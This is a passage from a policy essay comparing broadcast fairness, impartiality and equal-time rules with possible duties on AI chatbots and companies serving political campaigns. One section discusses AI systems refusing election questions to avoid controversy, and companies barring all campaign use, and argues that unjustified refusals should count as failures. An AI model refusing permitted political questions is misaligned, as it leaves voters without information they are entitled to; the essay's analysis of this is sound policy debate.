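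Two narrower rules grew out of the doctrine. Under the *personal attack rule*, a station that aired an attack on someone involved in a public issue had a week to notify the person, supply a script or tape, and offer a chance to respond on air. Under the *political editorial rule*, a station that endorsed a candidate had to let the other candidates for that office reply.

Enforcement began with a complaint. The FCC would ask the station to respond, and might then hold a hearing and issue a ruling. It judged whether the station had acted reasonably and in good faith, not which view was right, and it overlooked honest mistakes. A station that lost usually had to give airtime to the missing view. In a bad enough case, the FCC could refuse to renew the station's licence, which would put it out of business.

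### Red Lion and the repeal

In November 1964, a small radio station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast a fifteen-minute talk by the evangelist Billy James Hargis. Hargis spent about two minutes of it attacking Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a hostile book about Barry Goldwater, that year's Republican candidate for president. Cook asked for free time to reply. The station's owner offered to sell him fifteen minutes for $7.50, the price Hargis had paid. The FCC ordered the station to give Cook the time for free, and the station took the case to the Supreme Court.

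The Court upheld the FCC's order and both reply rules in 1969, by eight votes to none. Its best-known reason was scarcity. Two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place, so the government has to choose a few broadcasters and turn the rest away. The Court concluded that the chosen broadcasters hold their frequencies partly on behalf of everyone else, and that what counts most is "the right of the viewers and listeners, not the right of the broadcasters". It added that it could reconsider if experience showed that the rules reduced the volume and quality of coverage.

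In 1985, after an inquiry into whether the fairness doctrine was still necessary or constitutional, the FCC itself concluded that listeners now had plenty of other sources. It also found that the doctrine had a *chilling effect*, meaning that fear of the rule kept a good deal of lawful speech off the air. The FCC waited two years to act because it was unclear whether Congress had written the doctrine into law. An appeals court decided that Congress had not, and Congress then passed a bill to do so, which President Reagan vetoed. In August 1987 the FCC refused to punish a television station in Syracuse, New York, for breaking the doctrine, and abolished it. The FCC also objected to having to judge which issues mattered and which views on them deserved airtime.

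The courts have never settled the constitutional question. The appeals court that reviewed the repeal accepted the FCC's view that the doctrine no longer served the public, and did not rule on the First Amendment. The two reply rules survived until 2000. *Red Lion* is still a valid precedent, but still disputed. In *The Supreme Court Should Overturn the Fairness Doctrine*, published in The Regulatory Review in October 2025, the law professor Richard Pierce called on the Court to overrule it because most viewing no longer depends on the airwaves and because the FCC's remaining power over licences and mergers is open to abuse by presidents. Daniel Suhr, who runs a conservative legal group called the Center for American Rights, replied in the same publication with *No Need for the Supreme Court to Revisit the Fairness Doctrine*. He compares a broadcaster to a company that manages a city park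 under contract, and argues that because the park belongs to the public, the company may not fill 97% of the calendar with one side's rallies.

### Did the doctrine suppress debate?

The FCC's main argument for repeal was that stations were safest covering as little controversy as possible. The agency rarely punished a station for ignoring public issues, but it sometimes acted when a station covered an issue and left out a side.

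Hazlett and Sosa tested this by comparing radio before and after repeal. They used an industry yearbook that lists each format a station broadcasts for more than twenty hours a week, and sorted the formats into music, information (news, talk and public affairs), religious, foreign-language and mixed.

| Share of station formats | 1975 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| AM, information | 4.29% | 27.60% |
| AM, music | 90.8% | 51.7% |
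| FM, information | 4.64% | 7.39% |
| FM, music | 89.8% | 79.6% |

Nearly all of the AM increase, 20.89 percentage points, came after 1987. Hazlett and Sosa found that the change in AM radio after repeal was statistically significant, while deregulation in 1981 had made little difference. The 1981 changes removed a guideline that AM stations give 8% of their airtime to something other than entertainment, yet information formats did not collapse.

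Magarian gives the study "little credence". He objects that correlation doesn't show causation, and he offers a simpler explanation. FM sounds better, the number of FM stations doubled over the period, and AM stations that could no longer compete on music needed something else to broadcast. The table gives him some support, since repeal freed both bands on the same day but only AM changed much. Hazlett and Sosa reply in effect that AM had an advantage in talk and repeal let it use that advantage, but this makes repeal one cause among several.

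The yearbook also doesn't show the loss that defenders of the doctrine feared most, because a music station that dropped its weekly public affairs programme would still count as a music station. Magarian cites evidence that public affairs programming did fall in the first years of deregulation. Both findings can be true if a few stations switched to talk full time while many others cut back on public affairs.

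More recent work makes it harder to dismiss repeal as a coincidence. *From the Dial to the Aisle* (Pienkny, 2025) used newly digitised audience data and found that the number of talk stations was flat before 1987 and nearly quintupled in the decade after. Talk radio's audience grew by 38% between 1987 and 1998, while the audience for all other radio grew by 4%. Pienkny attributes some of the growth to satellites, which had made it cheap to send one show to hundreds of stations. He also thinks the doctrine would have forced a station that carried three hours of a partisan host to carry three hours of the other side. That overstates the rule, which required a reasonable opportunity for opposing views rather than equal time, but a nervous station manager might have read it the way Pienkny does.

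Almost all the growth was in conservative shows. By 1993 Rush Limbaugh's show was on 610 stations, and in 2010 eight of the ten most popular radio hosts were conservative and none was liberal. So repeal probably increased the amount of political talk on the radio, as its supporters predicted, but it also made that talk less balanced, as its opponents predicted. The loss of balance may also have affected elections. Pienkny estimates that the counties most exposed to the boom moved about four points towards Republicans in presidential elections, compared with the least exposed. His method assumes that, without the boom, voting in places with little talk radio in 1980 would have followed the same trend as elsewhere.

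The direct evidence that the fairness doctrine chilled speech is mixed. The television anchor Dan Rather told the FCC that staff at his first big radio station discussed what the regulator might think of a story, a worry he had hardly known at a newspaper. In California, supporters of a referendum on bottle recycling wired 500 stations to demand free time if they ran the drinks industry's advertisements, and two thirds refused to run them. But Magarian reports that in 1980 the FCC received over 20,000 fairness complaints and ruled against a broadcaster in six cases. By one calculation he cites, an average station would face an FCC inquiry once in 73 years and lose once in 1,300. In a Senate survey, only 9% of broadcasters thought the doctrine discouraged controversial programmes.

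These findings are easier to reconcile than the two camps suggest. In most years, the doctrine was of little concern to most stations. It became expensive when an organised group used it, because answering a complaint cost money even if the station won, and small stations had the least to spend. Partisans in both the Kennedy and Nixon years understood this well. Magarian proposes that Congress redesign the rule to define the duties more precisely, bar government officials from filing complaints, enforce the duty to cover public issues, and ask stations for real debate instead of perfect balance.

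### Britain still has a balance rule

British broadcasters work under a stricter duty than the American one ever was. The Communications Act 2003 requires *due impartiality* from every licensed television and radio service, a duty that newspapers and websites don't have. "Due" means appropriate to the subject and the programme, so a broadcaster needn't give every view equal time. Ofcom, the communications regulator, sets out the rules in its Broadcasting Code. News must be duly accurate and impartial. Other programmes on political controversy must also be duly impartial, but a broadcaster may achieve this over a series of linked programmes. On the biggest issues, a broadcaster must include a suitably wide range of significant views and give each due weight. Ofcom can order a correction, fine a broadcaster, or revoke its licence.

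In 2019 Ofcom fined RT, the Russian state channel, £200,000 for breaking Britain's broadcast impartiality rules in seven programmes, most of them about the Salisbury poisonings or the war in Syria. RT argued that viewers could get the opposite case from the rest of the British media. The High Court rejected this argument in 2020, and the Court of Appeal did the same in 2021. Each channel has to be impartial in its own output. RT's argument is much the same as the argument that users of a slanted chatbot can always try another one.

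GB News, a right-leaning channel, did better in court. Ofcom had ruled that two episodes of a show hosted by Jacob Rees-Mogg, then a Conservative member of parliament, broke the rules because a politician had read out news. In February 2025 the High Court quashed both decisions. The judge held that Ofcom had applied the rules for news programmes to a current affairs programme, which the code treats differently. Ofcom dropped three similar rulings and proposed a tighter rule on politicians who present news. Ofcom had separately fined GB News £100,000 over an hour-long question-and-answer programme with Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and GB News also challenged that fine in court.

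British broadcasters cover politics heavily, which counts against the claim that a balance rule must drive controversy off the air. The comparison with the United States is imperfect, because the BBC has public funding and a duty to inform that no American network shares. The GB News case shows how much can depend on definitions. Ofcom had decades of practice, a detailed code and a recording of every programme, but still lost over what counts as news.

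### Duties already placed on AI: the United States

Governments have begun to place duties of this kind on AI. The July 2025 executive order that Barthold discusses, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", sets two principles for the models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to prioritize accuracy and admit uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers, though the model may still produce partisan material for a user who asks for it.

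The order's wording is not neutral, since it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion. David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, said that this was its main target, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025). But Axios found that the guidance that followed read like ordinary rules for high-risk contracts and used "woke" only when citing the order's title.

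The Office of Management and Budget published that guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), on 11 December 2025. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to write the two principles into their procurement rules for language models and to set up a way for staff to report answers that violate them. Agencies also have to review existing contracts and amend them where necessary, as Government Executive (2025) reported. National security systems are exempt. Vendors that violate the principles could lose the contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a law firm's note to clients.

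Agencies are still putting the guidance into practice. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter applying the guidance within that department, dates from May 2026, two months after the deadline. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. If she is right, a vendor can comply largely by producing documents, and the order may have little effect on a model's answers about politics. That would reassure people who feared an official test of ideology but disappoint those who wanted balance. The order also does nothing directly for a voter who uses ChatGPT at home, unless a company decides that it is easier to build one model for everyone.

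### Duties already placed on AI: Brazil

Brazil's rules do reach ordinary voters. Its Superior Electoral Court runs the country's elections and writes binding rules for them. In 2024 it banned deepfakes in campaigns and bots that pose as a candidate in conversation with voters. For the October 2026 general election, it also barred AI providers from recommending candidates, even to users who ask.

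This rule is closer to the American rule of the early 1940s than to the one of 1949. It treats candidates alike by keeping the chatbot from backing any of them, and does not require it to present each one's case. One practical advantage is that anyone can check compliance by asking a chatbot whom to vote for, whereas a slanted description of a candidate's record is much harder to prove. Brazilian electoral judges can order online services to remove material at short notice, but these powers work best on public posts. A private answer comes to light only if the user saves it and complains.

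The ban on recommendations also takes help away from voters. Brazilians in the larger states choose members of congress from hundreds of candidates, and few people can research them all. A similar ban would take help away from the Americans who asked Claude about judicial races and ballot measures. Listing the candidates who share a voter's stated views, as Claude did for the Californian with 61 candidates for governor, is a borderline case between informing and recommending.

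### Does scarcity have a counterpart in AI?

The American case for a duty of balance rested on a shortage of broadcast frequencies, and AI has no similar shortage. One company's chatbot doesn't interfere with another's, and nobody needs a licence to launch one. Ugland (2005), in *The Fairness Doctrine Redux*, expected courts to strike down a fairness doctrine for print, cable or the internet "posthaste".

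The AI market is concentrated. ChatGPT receives roughly two thirds of chatbot visits, a larger share than any single radio station had, and very few companies can afford to train the strongest models. But Hazlett (2018) points out in *Making the Fairness Doctrine Great Again* that the Miami Herald dominated the supply of news in its region, and the Supreme Court still would not make it print a candidate's reply. Critics of *Red Lion* have long said that frequencies were no scarcer than ink, paper or anything else a publisher needs. That could mean either that the government should never have regulated broadcasting this way or that it could have regulated newspapers too. American courts have so far adopted neither position and still treat broadcasting as an exception.

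Samples and Matzko (2020) oppose such regulation, but their *Social Media Regulation in the Public Interest* lists other grounds that the media scholar Philip Napoli has offered for extending it to the internet. One is that a medium may be so pervasive that people can't avoid it. This fits radio better than a chatbot, which answers only when someone asks. Another is that the medium uses a public resource. Suhr's park analogy depends on the same idea, and he contrasts licensed stations with the New York Times, which owes no such duty because it is private. By his reasoning, OpenAI owes no such duty either. The analogy works for AI only where the public owns or buys the system, as with a chatbot on a government website, and the procurement order already applies there.

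Even Magarian, who wants the fairness doctrine back, would not extend it to the internet. He thinks such controls would be implausible and undesirable online, and he would use the older media to supply the shared debate that the internet lacks. He was writing in 2008, when going online meant choosing among many sources. A voter who asks a chatbot a question gets one answer, often with no sign of what it left out, and in that respect she is more like a listener with one station than a reader with a search engine. This is probably the best argument for a duty of balance in AI, because it appeals to the listener's interest that *Red Lion* put first and doesn't depend on broadcast frequencies being scarce. It may persuade a legislature in a country like Britain, where broadcasters already have such a duty, but *Moody* would be an obstacle in the United States.

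### What counts as an opposing view in a private answer?

People treated unfairly in a broadcast can find out and reply to the same audience, because the broadcast is public and the same for everyone. A chatbot's answers are private and vary between users. If ChatGPT garbles a candidate's tax plan, she may never hear about it, and if she does, she has no way to reach the users who read the answer. OpenAI can correct the model, but not the answers it has already given. The personal attack rule, the most concrete part of the old fairness doctrine, therefore has no workable equivalent for chatbots.

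The duty to air contrasting views could apply to each answer. That seems sensible when a voter asks what rent control would do, but absurd when a tenants' group asks for a speech in favour of it and the model has to add three paragraphs against. The US order and OpenAI's behaviour rules both exempt partisan work that the user requests, and any legal duty would need to do the same.

Measuring balance across many answers, as the British rule does across linked programmes, has a worse problem. Suppose a chatbot guesses each user's politics and tells conservatives and liberals what each group likes to hear. Its answers as a whole would be balanced, but no user would see an opposing view. Television viewers can at least come across the other side later in the series.

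That leaves even-handedness, or whether the model serves opposing requests equally well. The distinction between neutrality rules and diversity rules helps explain its appeal. Law professor Eugene Volokh draws it in The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Viewpoint Diversity" Requirements as a New Fairness Doctrine* (2025), which compares the fairness doctrine with the "viewpoint diversity" that the Trump administration has sought from universities as a condition of federal funding. A neutrality rule forbids a university to treat a scholar worse for her opinions. A diversity rule requires it to have a range of opinions, so somebody has to decide which opinions belong and how much of each is enough. The fairness doctrine was a diversity rule, and most of its troubles came from those decisions.

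Volokh writes about universities, but the distinction also applies to AI. Even-handedness is mostly a neutrality rule. An examiner can ask for the best case for a tax cut and the best case against it, then compare the two, without first deciding how many views on taxation exist. The examiner still has to use judgment in choosing the pairs. Few people would want equally strong essays on whether polls close at eight or at nine. The security of postal voting is harder to classify, because it is partly a question of fact and partly a real dispute, and the parties disagree about which part is which.

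An even-handedness rule would also need to cover refusals to answer. American stations avoided trouble under the fairness doctrine by avoiding controversy, and an AI company can do so more easily by having its model decline to answer. Google already leaves AI-written answers out of its default search results for election queries, even though no balance law requires it to. If regulators punished slanted answers but ignored refusals, other companies would have good reason to do the same, and voters would lose a source of information that many find useful. A duty of balance for AI would therefore have to count an unjustified refusal as a failure. The FCC could likewise fault stations for staying silent, but Magarian finds that it did so only once, in 1976, against a West Virginia radio station that had ignored a dispute over strip mining.

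## The case for equal access for rival campaigns

A duty of balance requires somebody to decide which views deserve a hearing and whether a company has presented them fairly. Equal access avoids most of those decisions. Under this proposal, an AI company must let rival campaigns do whatever it lets one campaign do with a tool, on the same terms. If a company lets a senator's campaign run a chatbot for voters, her challenger can run one too. An inspector would compare what each campaign was allowed to do, what it was charged and how long it waited, and would not have to read anything either chatbot wrote.

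The proposal covers usage policies, not model behaviour rules. It gives no remedy to a candidate whom ChatGPT describes badly to voters, because she has not lost access to anything. But equal access is easier to check than the fairness of an answer. Congress has applied a similar rule to broadcasters since 1934, and it remained in force after the fairness doctrine ended.

### How the equal-time rule works

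Under the U.S. Code section *Candidates for public office*, any station that lets a legally qualified candidate use its facilities must "afford equal opportunities" to every other candidate for the same office. This rule does not require the station to admit the first candidate.

Under the FCC's *Legally qualified candidates for public office* (2021), a candidate must have publicly announced that she is running, must be eligible to hold the office and, broadly, must have either a place on the ballot or a serious write-in campaign. The bar for seriousness is fairly low, since the Code of Federal Regulations' *Equal opportunities* (2010) counts a campaign headquarters as evidence even if it is the candidate's home.

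A "use" is any broadcast that contains a candidate's identifiable voice or image, according to PBS, and the rule applies to state and local races as well as federal ones. The candidate doesn't have to mention politics. A weather presenter who runs for city council therefore creates an obligation for her station each time she goes on air, and the FCC (2022) notes that a station may ask such an employee to take leave until she is no longer a candidate. Rivals don't have to pay for their time if the first candidate paid nothing, and they are entitled to comparable time and placement, so a slot at three in the morning would not make up for one in prime time.

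Congress wanted to encourage news coverage of campaigns, so in 1959 it exempted four kinds of programme from the equal-time rule: newscasts, news interviews, documentaries in which the candidate's appearance is incidental, and live coverage of news events. Each must be "bona fide", or genuine. In 1960 Congress suspended the rule for the presidential race, which let the networks broadcast debates between John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon without inviting minor-party nominees.

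Several other duties support the main one:

- A station may not censor what a candidate broadcasts under the rule. The Supreme Court has held that the station is therefore not liable if the candidate libels someone.
- In the 45 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election, a station may charge a candidate no more than its lowest rate for the same class and amount of time. Federal candidates lose this discount if they refer to an opponent in an advertisement without identifying themselves and stating their approval.
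- Stations must give or sell "reasonable access" to candidates for federal office, as the FCC's *The Law of Political Broadcasting & Cablecasting* (1984) explains. Candidates for governor or mayor have no such right.
- Stations must keep a public file of requests to buy political airtime, with the price, the buyer and whether the station accepted. FCC rules add free airtime to the file. A campaign can look up what its opponent got and ask for the same.

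Equal-access rules are mostly mechanical to apply. Someone has to check who appeared, for how long and at what price, but not whether a candidate's speech was fair. The news exemptions require more judgment, because someone has to decide what counts as genuine news.

### The rule's revival in 2026

Late-night hosts had long interviewed candidates without offering time to their rivals. They relied on a 2006 ruling by the FCC's Media Bureau that the interviews on Jay Leno's *Tonight Show* were bona fide news. On 21 January 2026, the bureau warned broadcasters against relying on it. The FCC (2026) said that the ruling covered only Leno's programme and that it had seen no evidence that any current talk show would qualify. It added that a programme "motivated by partisan purposes" could not. Shows that wanted certainty could ask for their own ruling. According to the Tennessee Association of Broadcasters'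 *FCC Media Bureau Tells Broadcasters that Candidate Appearances on Talk Programs* (2026), this changed how the law had commonly been read for thirty years.

The case for stricter enforcement drew on a count by the Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press. The Washington Examiner's *FCC warns late-night and daytime talk shows about political equal-time exemptions* reported that the group found 31 Democrats and no Republican officeholders had appeared on late-night shows between July and December 2025. The imbalance is striking, but the equal-time rule concerns candidates, and the count does not show how many guests were running for office or how many Republicans had turned down invitations.

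The FCC's warning also looked uneven. The Michigan Association of Broadcasters' *FCC Issues Public Notice on Equal Opportunities for Appearances on Non-News Programs* (2026) points out that the rule binds radio and television equally, but the notice concentrated on television. A law firm's alert, *FCC Equal Opportunities Rule May Apply to Talk Shows* (2026), concluded that the same reasoning appeared to apply to radio. The FCC had thus warned television, the medium accused of favouring Democrats, while saying little about talk radio, which is overwhelmingly conservative.

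The warning soon affected a campaign. On 16 February, Stephen Colbert told viewers of CBS's *Late Show* that the network's lawyers had barred him from airing an interview with James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas. CBS denied this in a statement quoted by The Texas Tribune (2026). The network said it had advised the show that the interview could entitle two other candidates, including Representative Jasmine Crockett, to equal time, and had suggested ways to provide it. Anna Gomez, an FCC commissioner, called the decision "corporate capitulation", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

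Early voting began the next day. Colbert put the interview on YouTube, where the equal-time rule does not apply, and it drew more than 3.3 million views within a day, according to FOX 29's *Stephen Colbert says CBS nixed interview with James Talarico* (2026).

On CBS's account, the rule worked as Congress intended. Crockett was Talarico's rival for the Democratic nomination, so the rule would have protected one Democrat from another and helped neither party. On Colbert's account, the network suppressed an interview because it feared a regulator. Both accounts could be true, but the rule produced an odd result either way, since Talarico reached a large audience online and his rivals got no matching time from CBS.

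The episode weakens the claim that equal access needs no political judgment. Officials can apply the basic duty mostly by measuring airtime, but an exemption that depends on whether a producer has "partisan purposes" lets them investigate the motives of some broadcasters and not others. An equal-access rule for AI should therefore have few exemptions, all based on facts that anyone can check.

### Free help as an illegal contribution

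American campaign-finance law already restricts favouritism in pricing. Corporations may not contribute to federal candidates, and providing a service for less than the usual charge counts as a contribution. If Anthropic gave one Senate candidate $50,000 worth of Claude to help her win and billed her opponent in full, it would be making an illegal contribution of $50,000.

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces this law, has had to decide when a technology company may help campaigns for free. In one case, Microsoft wanted to give extra account security to "election-sensitive" customers, including candidates, party committees, non-profit organisations and the vendors that serve them. The FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2018-11* (2018) approved the plan because Microsoft would offer the service on a nonpartisan basis and for commercial reasons. A hacked campaign could damage Microsoft's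 reputation, and protecting campaigns would give it useful data about attackers. A wish for goodwill would not have been enough. In 1996 the FEC had told CompuServe that giving candidates free online accounts would be an illegal contribution, even if the company got publicity in return.

The Campaign Legal Center's *Comments on Advisory Opinion Request 2018-11, Draft A* (2018) pointed out that Microsoft was not offering the same free service to its non-political customers. An AI company that gives every campaign a free election package treats the parties alike, but the package is still a gift to politicians unless the company has a business reason for it.

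The law also does not ban all favouritism. The FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2017-06* (2017) allowed a phone app that rounded up users' card purchases and donated the change to candidates, all of them Democrats. The app's founders argued that a bipartisan version would not sell. The FEC accepted this and repeated that a vendor "need not make its services available to committees representing all political ideologies" if it chooses its customers by commercial criteria. An AI company could presumably turn away one party's campaigns for commercial reasons too. An equal-access rule would forbid this whatever the motive.

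### The Gmail dispute

The dispute over Gmail's spam filter is the closest precedent for accusations of partisan enforcement against an AI company. A spam filter is a classifier, like the programs that AI companies use to detect violations of their policies. Google applies the same filter to every sender, but Republicans have accused the company for years of hiding their emails.

The main evidence comes from *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022), a study by four computer scientists at North Carolina State University. They opened 102 accounts on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo before the 2020 election and signed them up for emails from 2 presidential, 78 Senate and 156 House candidates. They collected 318,108 emails between July and November. They left most of the accounts untouched, but in others they read every email, or regularly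 moved all of them into or out of the spam folder.

| Service and what the researchers did | Republican emails marked as spam | Democratic emails marked as spam |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail, left untouched | 67.6% | 8.2% |
| Outlook, left untouched | 75.4% | 95.8% |
| Gmail, after moving all inbox emails to spam | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gmail, after moving all spam emails to the inbox | 5.3% | 0% |

Yahoo also leaned against Democrats, by 14.2 percentage points. Merely reading the emails made little difference on any service.

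To test whether Republican emails simply looked more like spam, Iqbal and colleagues paired them with Democratic emails that had similar wording, length, links and use of capitals. Gmail's gap shrank for some topics but stayed above 40 points, and they concluded that the sender's party seemed to play some role. They had "no reason to believe" the companies had created the bias deliberately, and wrote that the filters might have learned it from voters who marked campaign emails as spam.

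The matching left out much of what a spam filter uses. Google objected that the study had not accounted for whether senders authenticated their emails or how other recipients had treated them. Krebs on Security (2025), a site that covers computer crime, quotes a specialist who blames "the mechanics" of sending. Whatever the emails contain, filters penalise senders who hit spam traps, addresses set up to catch careless bulk mailers. This explanation is plausible, but Outlook and Yahoo received emails from the same campaigns and leaned the other way, so careless Republican mailing can't fully explain the difference unless the three filters weigh the evidence very differently.

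Google responded by proposing a pilot in which campaign emails would skip the usual spam detection and go to the inbox unless the recipient opted out. Any federal candidate's committee, party committee or leadership PAC (a fund that a politician uses to support others) could join. Each had to prove its identity with its FEC registration, include a one-click unsubscribe link, honour unsubscribe requests within 24 hours, and let Google scan its links for fraud.

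Both parties objected to Google's plan to keep campaign emails out of spam. The Republican senators' campaign committee drafted a letter calling it "unacceptable", and the Democratic National Committee warned that it would reward abusive fundraising, according to The Hill's *FEC draft says Google plan to keep campaign emails out of spam is lawful*. The FEC considered a draft opinion that would have found the pilot an illegal contribution, but its *Advisory Opinion 2022-14* (2022) allowed the pilot in August 2022 on much the same grounds as Microsoft's plan. Republican campaigns then did not sign up, according to The Hill's *FEC dismisses GOP complaint that Gmail spam filters favored Democrats* (2023).

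By then the Republican National Committee (RNC) had complained to the FEC that the filter was an illegal gift to Joe Biden and other Democrats. The commission dismissed the complaint 6–0 in January 2023, with Democratic and Republican commissioners in agreement. The FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2023) assumed for the sake of argument that the study had proved an unequal effect, but concluded that this did not matter because Google ran the filter for commercial reasons and not to influence an election. The commission also observed that Google had not specifically explained why the study found such a gap.

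The RNC sued Google in October 2022, alleging that Gmail had sent its emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September. According to Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter*, the RNC argued that the problem stopped once it sued, even though it was sending more emails. Goldman, a law professor, thinks the evidence of partisan bias "has never been credible". A federal court in California dismissed the case, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal on 16 January 2026. In *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026), the judges found that Google owed the RNC no special duty under California law. The RNC sent emails to Gmail users but was not a user itself, so it could not claim discrimination as a customer. The judges also worried that a duty of care towards senders would discourage useful spam filtering.

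Republicans had meanwhile pursued the issue through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose chairman wrote to Google's parent company, Alphabet, on 28 August 2025. His letter, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* (Ferguson, 2025), argued that a partisan filter could be an unfair or deceptive practice because consumers expect to hear from the candidates they choose. He warned that such filtering could lead to an investigation. He cited a newspaper report and complaints from Republican committees, and added that Google employees' known political preferences made the allegations more credible. Google replied that its filters use "objective signals" and treat all senders alike, according to The American Bazaar. The letter did not open an investigation, as Axios' *Scoop* (2025) noted, but Google would take the threat seriously even though it had just defeated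 a complaint at another agency.

In nearly four years, no official body has established why Gmail treated the two parties' emails so differently. The FEC had to determine only Google's purpose, and the courts only whether the RNC had a legal claim. A campaign that lost access to Claude would have one advantage over the RNC, because it would be a customer, but Anthropic's terms let the company suspend a customer on suspicion. A candidate who objected to ChatGPT's answers to voters would have the same problem as the RNC, because the voters would be the ones using the company's service.

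### A draft rule for AI companies

The dispute also shows that treating everyone under the same rule can produce very unequal results. An equal-access rule can't promise equal results without returning to the arguments over balance. It can promise equal terms and enough information for a campaign to find out whether it got them. A workable version might require the following of any company that sells a general-purpose AI system:

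1. *Permissions.* If the company lets one candidate use a product or feature for a purpose, it offers the same to every legally qualified candidate for that office.
2. *Prices.* Rivals pay the same price for the same service and volume. Free credits and discounts are open to all of them.
3. *Safeguard exceptions.* If the company relaxes a restriction for one campaign, for example so that its security staff can analyse malicious emails, rivals can get the same exception by meeting the same published conditions.
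4. *Support.* Rivals get equal access to technical staff, training and new models.
5. *Suspensions and appeals.* The company gives a specific reason for a suspension, and a person decides any appeal within a fixed time. In the 60 days before a general election, two days would be reasonable.
6. *Records.* The company publishes the date and type of each exception, refusal and suspension, and how long each appeal took. It keeps campaigns' prompts and documents private.

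Google's pilot is a good model for the third item because its entry conditions could be applied without judging a campaign's politics. The sixth item is adapted from the public file that broadcasters keep. Without it, a suspended campaign could not tell whether its opponent had been warned for the same thing. Even with it, somebody would have to judge whether two violations were alike, which may require a confidential review of the accounts or a statistical test of the company's enforcement.

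The duties should fall on the company that controls the general-purpose system, not on every consultant who builds on it. Democratic and Republican consultants have always chosen sides, and the FEC's 2017 opinion lets them. Anthropic could serve a Democratic consulting firm as long as it would serve a Republican one on the same terms.

A company could still comply with an equal-access rule by refusing every campaign. OpenAI's ban on scaled campaign messaging would easily comply, even if it affects campaigns unequally. To prevent blanket refusals, lawmakers could copy the reasonable-access rule for broadcasters and require companies to sell federal candidates some basic service. But forcing a company to help write political messages invites the constitutional objections that defeated Florida's right-of-reply law, so a rule about prices and appeal times is easier to defend.

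### Who counts as a rival, and what may they ask for?

AI companies can accommodate minor parties more easily than broadcasters can. A station can't give half an hour of prime time to each of 61 candidates for governor, but an AI company can sell them all accounts at little extra cost. Staff time is more limited, and a fraudster might declare a candidacy to get quick appeals. Requiring a place on the ballot or a registered campaign committee would exclude most of them. Write-in candidates could qualify by showing real campaign activity, as they do under the equal-time rule.

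Equal access is harder to apply to ballot measures because they have no candidates, and the equal-time rule does not cover them. An AI company could treat the registered committees for and against a measure as rivals. But one side may have five committees and the other none, and two committees may oppose the same tax for incompatible reasons. The company could avoid sorting committees into sides by offering every registered committee the same terms.

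Outside groups create a larger gap. Federal law lets corporations give money or services to super PACs that only spend independently of candidates, as the FEC acknowledged in a footnote to its opinion on Google's pilot. An AI company could therefore charge two Senate candidates the same price and give free, unrestricted service to a super PAC that supports one of them. Since AI companies already have interests in the super PACs fighting over AI regulation, a rule confined to candidates would not cover the favouritism that the public has most reason to suspect. Extending the rule to all registered political committees would close the gap for permissions and appeals. A ban on free service would be harder to defend, because companies would argue that they have a constitutional right to support groups they agree with.

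The broadcasting model fails when a candidate asks for deceptive content. A station must air a candidate's lies uncensored, but it only transmits them, and the law protects it from libel suits. An AI company under the same duty would have to fabricate a recording of an opponent for any candidate who asked. An equal-access rule for AI must therefore let companies refuse deceptive work, provided that they refuse it to everyone. That rule is harder to apply to an advertisement that quotes half of an opponent's sentence than to a fake recording. A company that allows one campaign's version and blocks the other's has to justify the difference by the advertisements' content.

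## The case for keeping AI out of campaigning

Some people think AI companies should refuse to help any campaign, though for anyone drafting an equal-access rule this is a loophole. They argue that a company that helps no campaign can't favour one, and that a flat refusal is easier to apply and defend than case-by-case judgments about whose message misleads. The company also doesn't have to match discounts, publish exceptions or judge attack ads that quote opponents selectively. If a senator's campaign manager complains that a chatbot wouldn't write her fundraising emails, the company can answer that it wouldn't write her challenger's either.

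Perplexity bars all use of its AI in campaigning, as Anthropic did in 2024, while OpenAI bars only bulk campaign messaging. These bans are usage policies, so they don't change how a model answers voters. They may even make those answers matter more. If a candidate can't run her own chatbot, a voter with questions about her tax plan may well ask ChatGPT and get OpenAI's account of the plan instead of hers.

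Online platforms tried abstention with political advertising several years before AI companies tried it with campaign writing.

### Platforms that stopped selling political ads

In October 2019 Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, announced that the company would stop selling political ads worldwide, arguing that politicians should earn an audience rather than buy one. Twitter gave up little revenue, having made less than $3 million from such ads in the 2018 US midterms. Donald Trump's campaign manager called the ban an attempt to silence conservatives. Senator Elizabeth Warren, then seeking the Democratic nomination, complained that an oil company could still buy ads defending itself while a climate group could not buy ads attacking it. Twitter compromised by allowing ads about causes as long as they did not push for a particular law or election result.

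Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, and in August 2023 the company, by then called X, let American candidates and parties advertise again after a ban of almost four years. The ban ended because the company changed owners, not because of any finding about the ban's effects.

In late 2019, Google limited how advertisers could target election ads instead of banning the ads. Advertisers could still target people by age, gender and postcode, but no longer by voter records or political leaning. Ellen Weintraub, then chair of the Federal Election Commission, had recommended a similar limit so that "a broad public can hear the speech and respond."

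Facebook and Google went further around the 2020 presidential election. Facebook accepted no new political ads in the last week of the campaign, and both companies paused US political ads when the polls closed because they feared false claims of victory. Google's pause lasted until 10 December. Facebook's lasted until March 2021, but it made an exception from mid-December for Georgia, where two runoffs on 5 January would decide control of the Senate. For about five weeks, none of the four candidates in those runoffs could buy ads on either platform. The pauses were neutrally worded and applied nationwide, but the country's most important campaign still under way was in Georgia.

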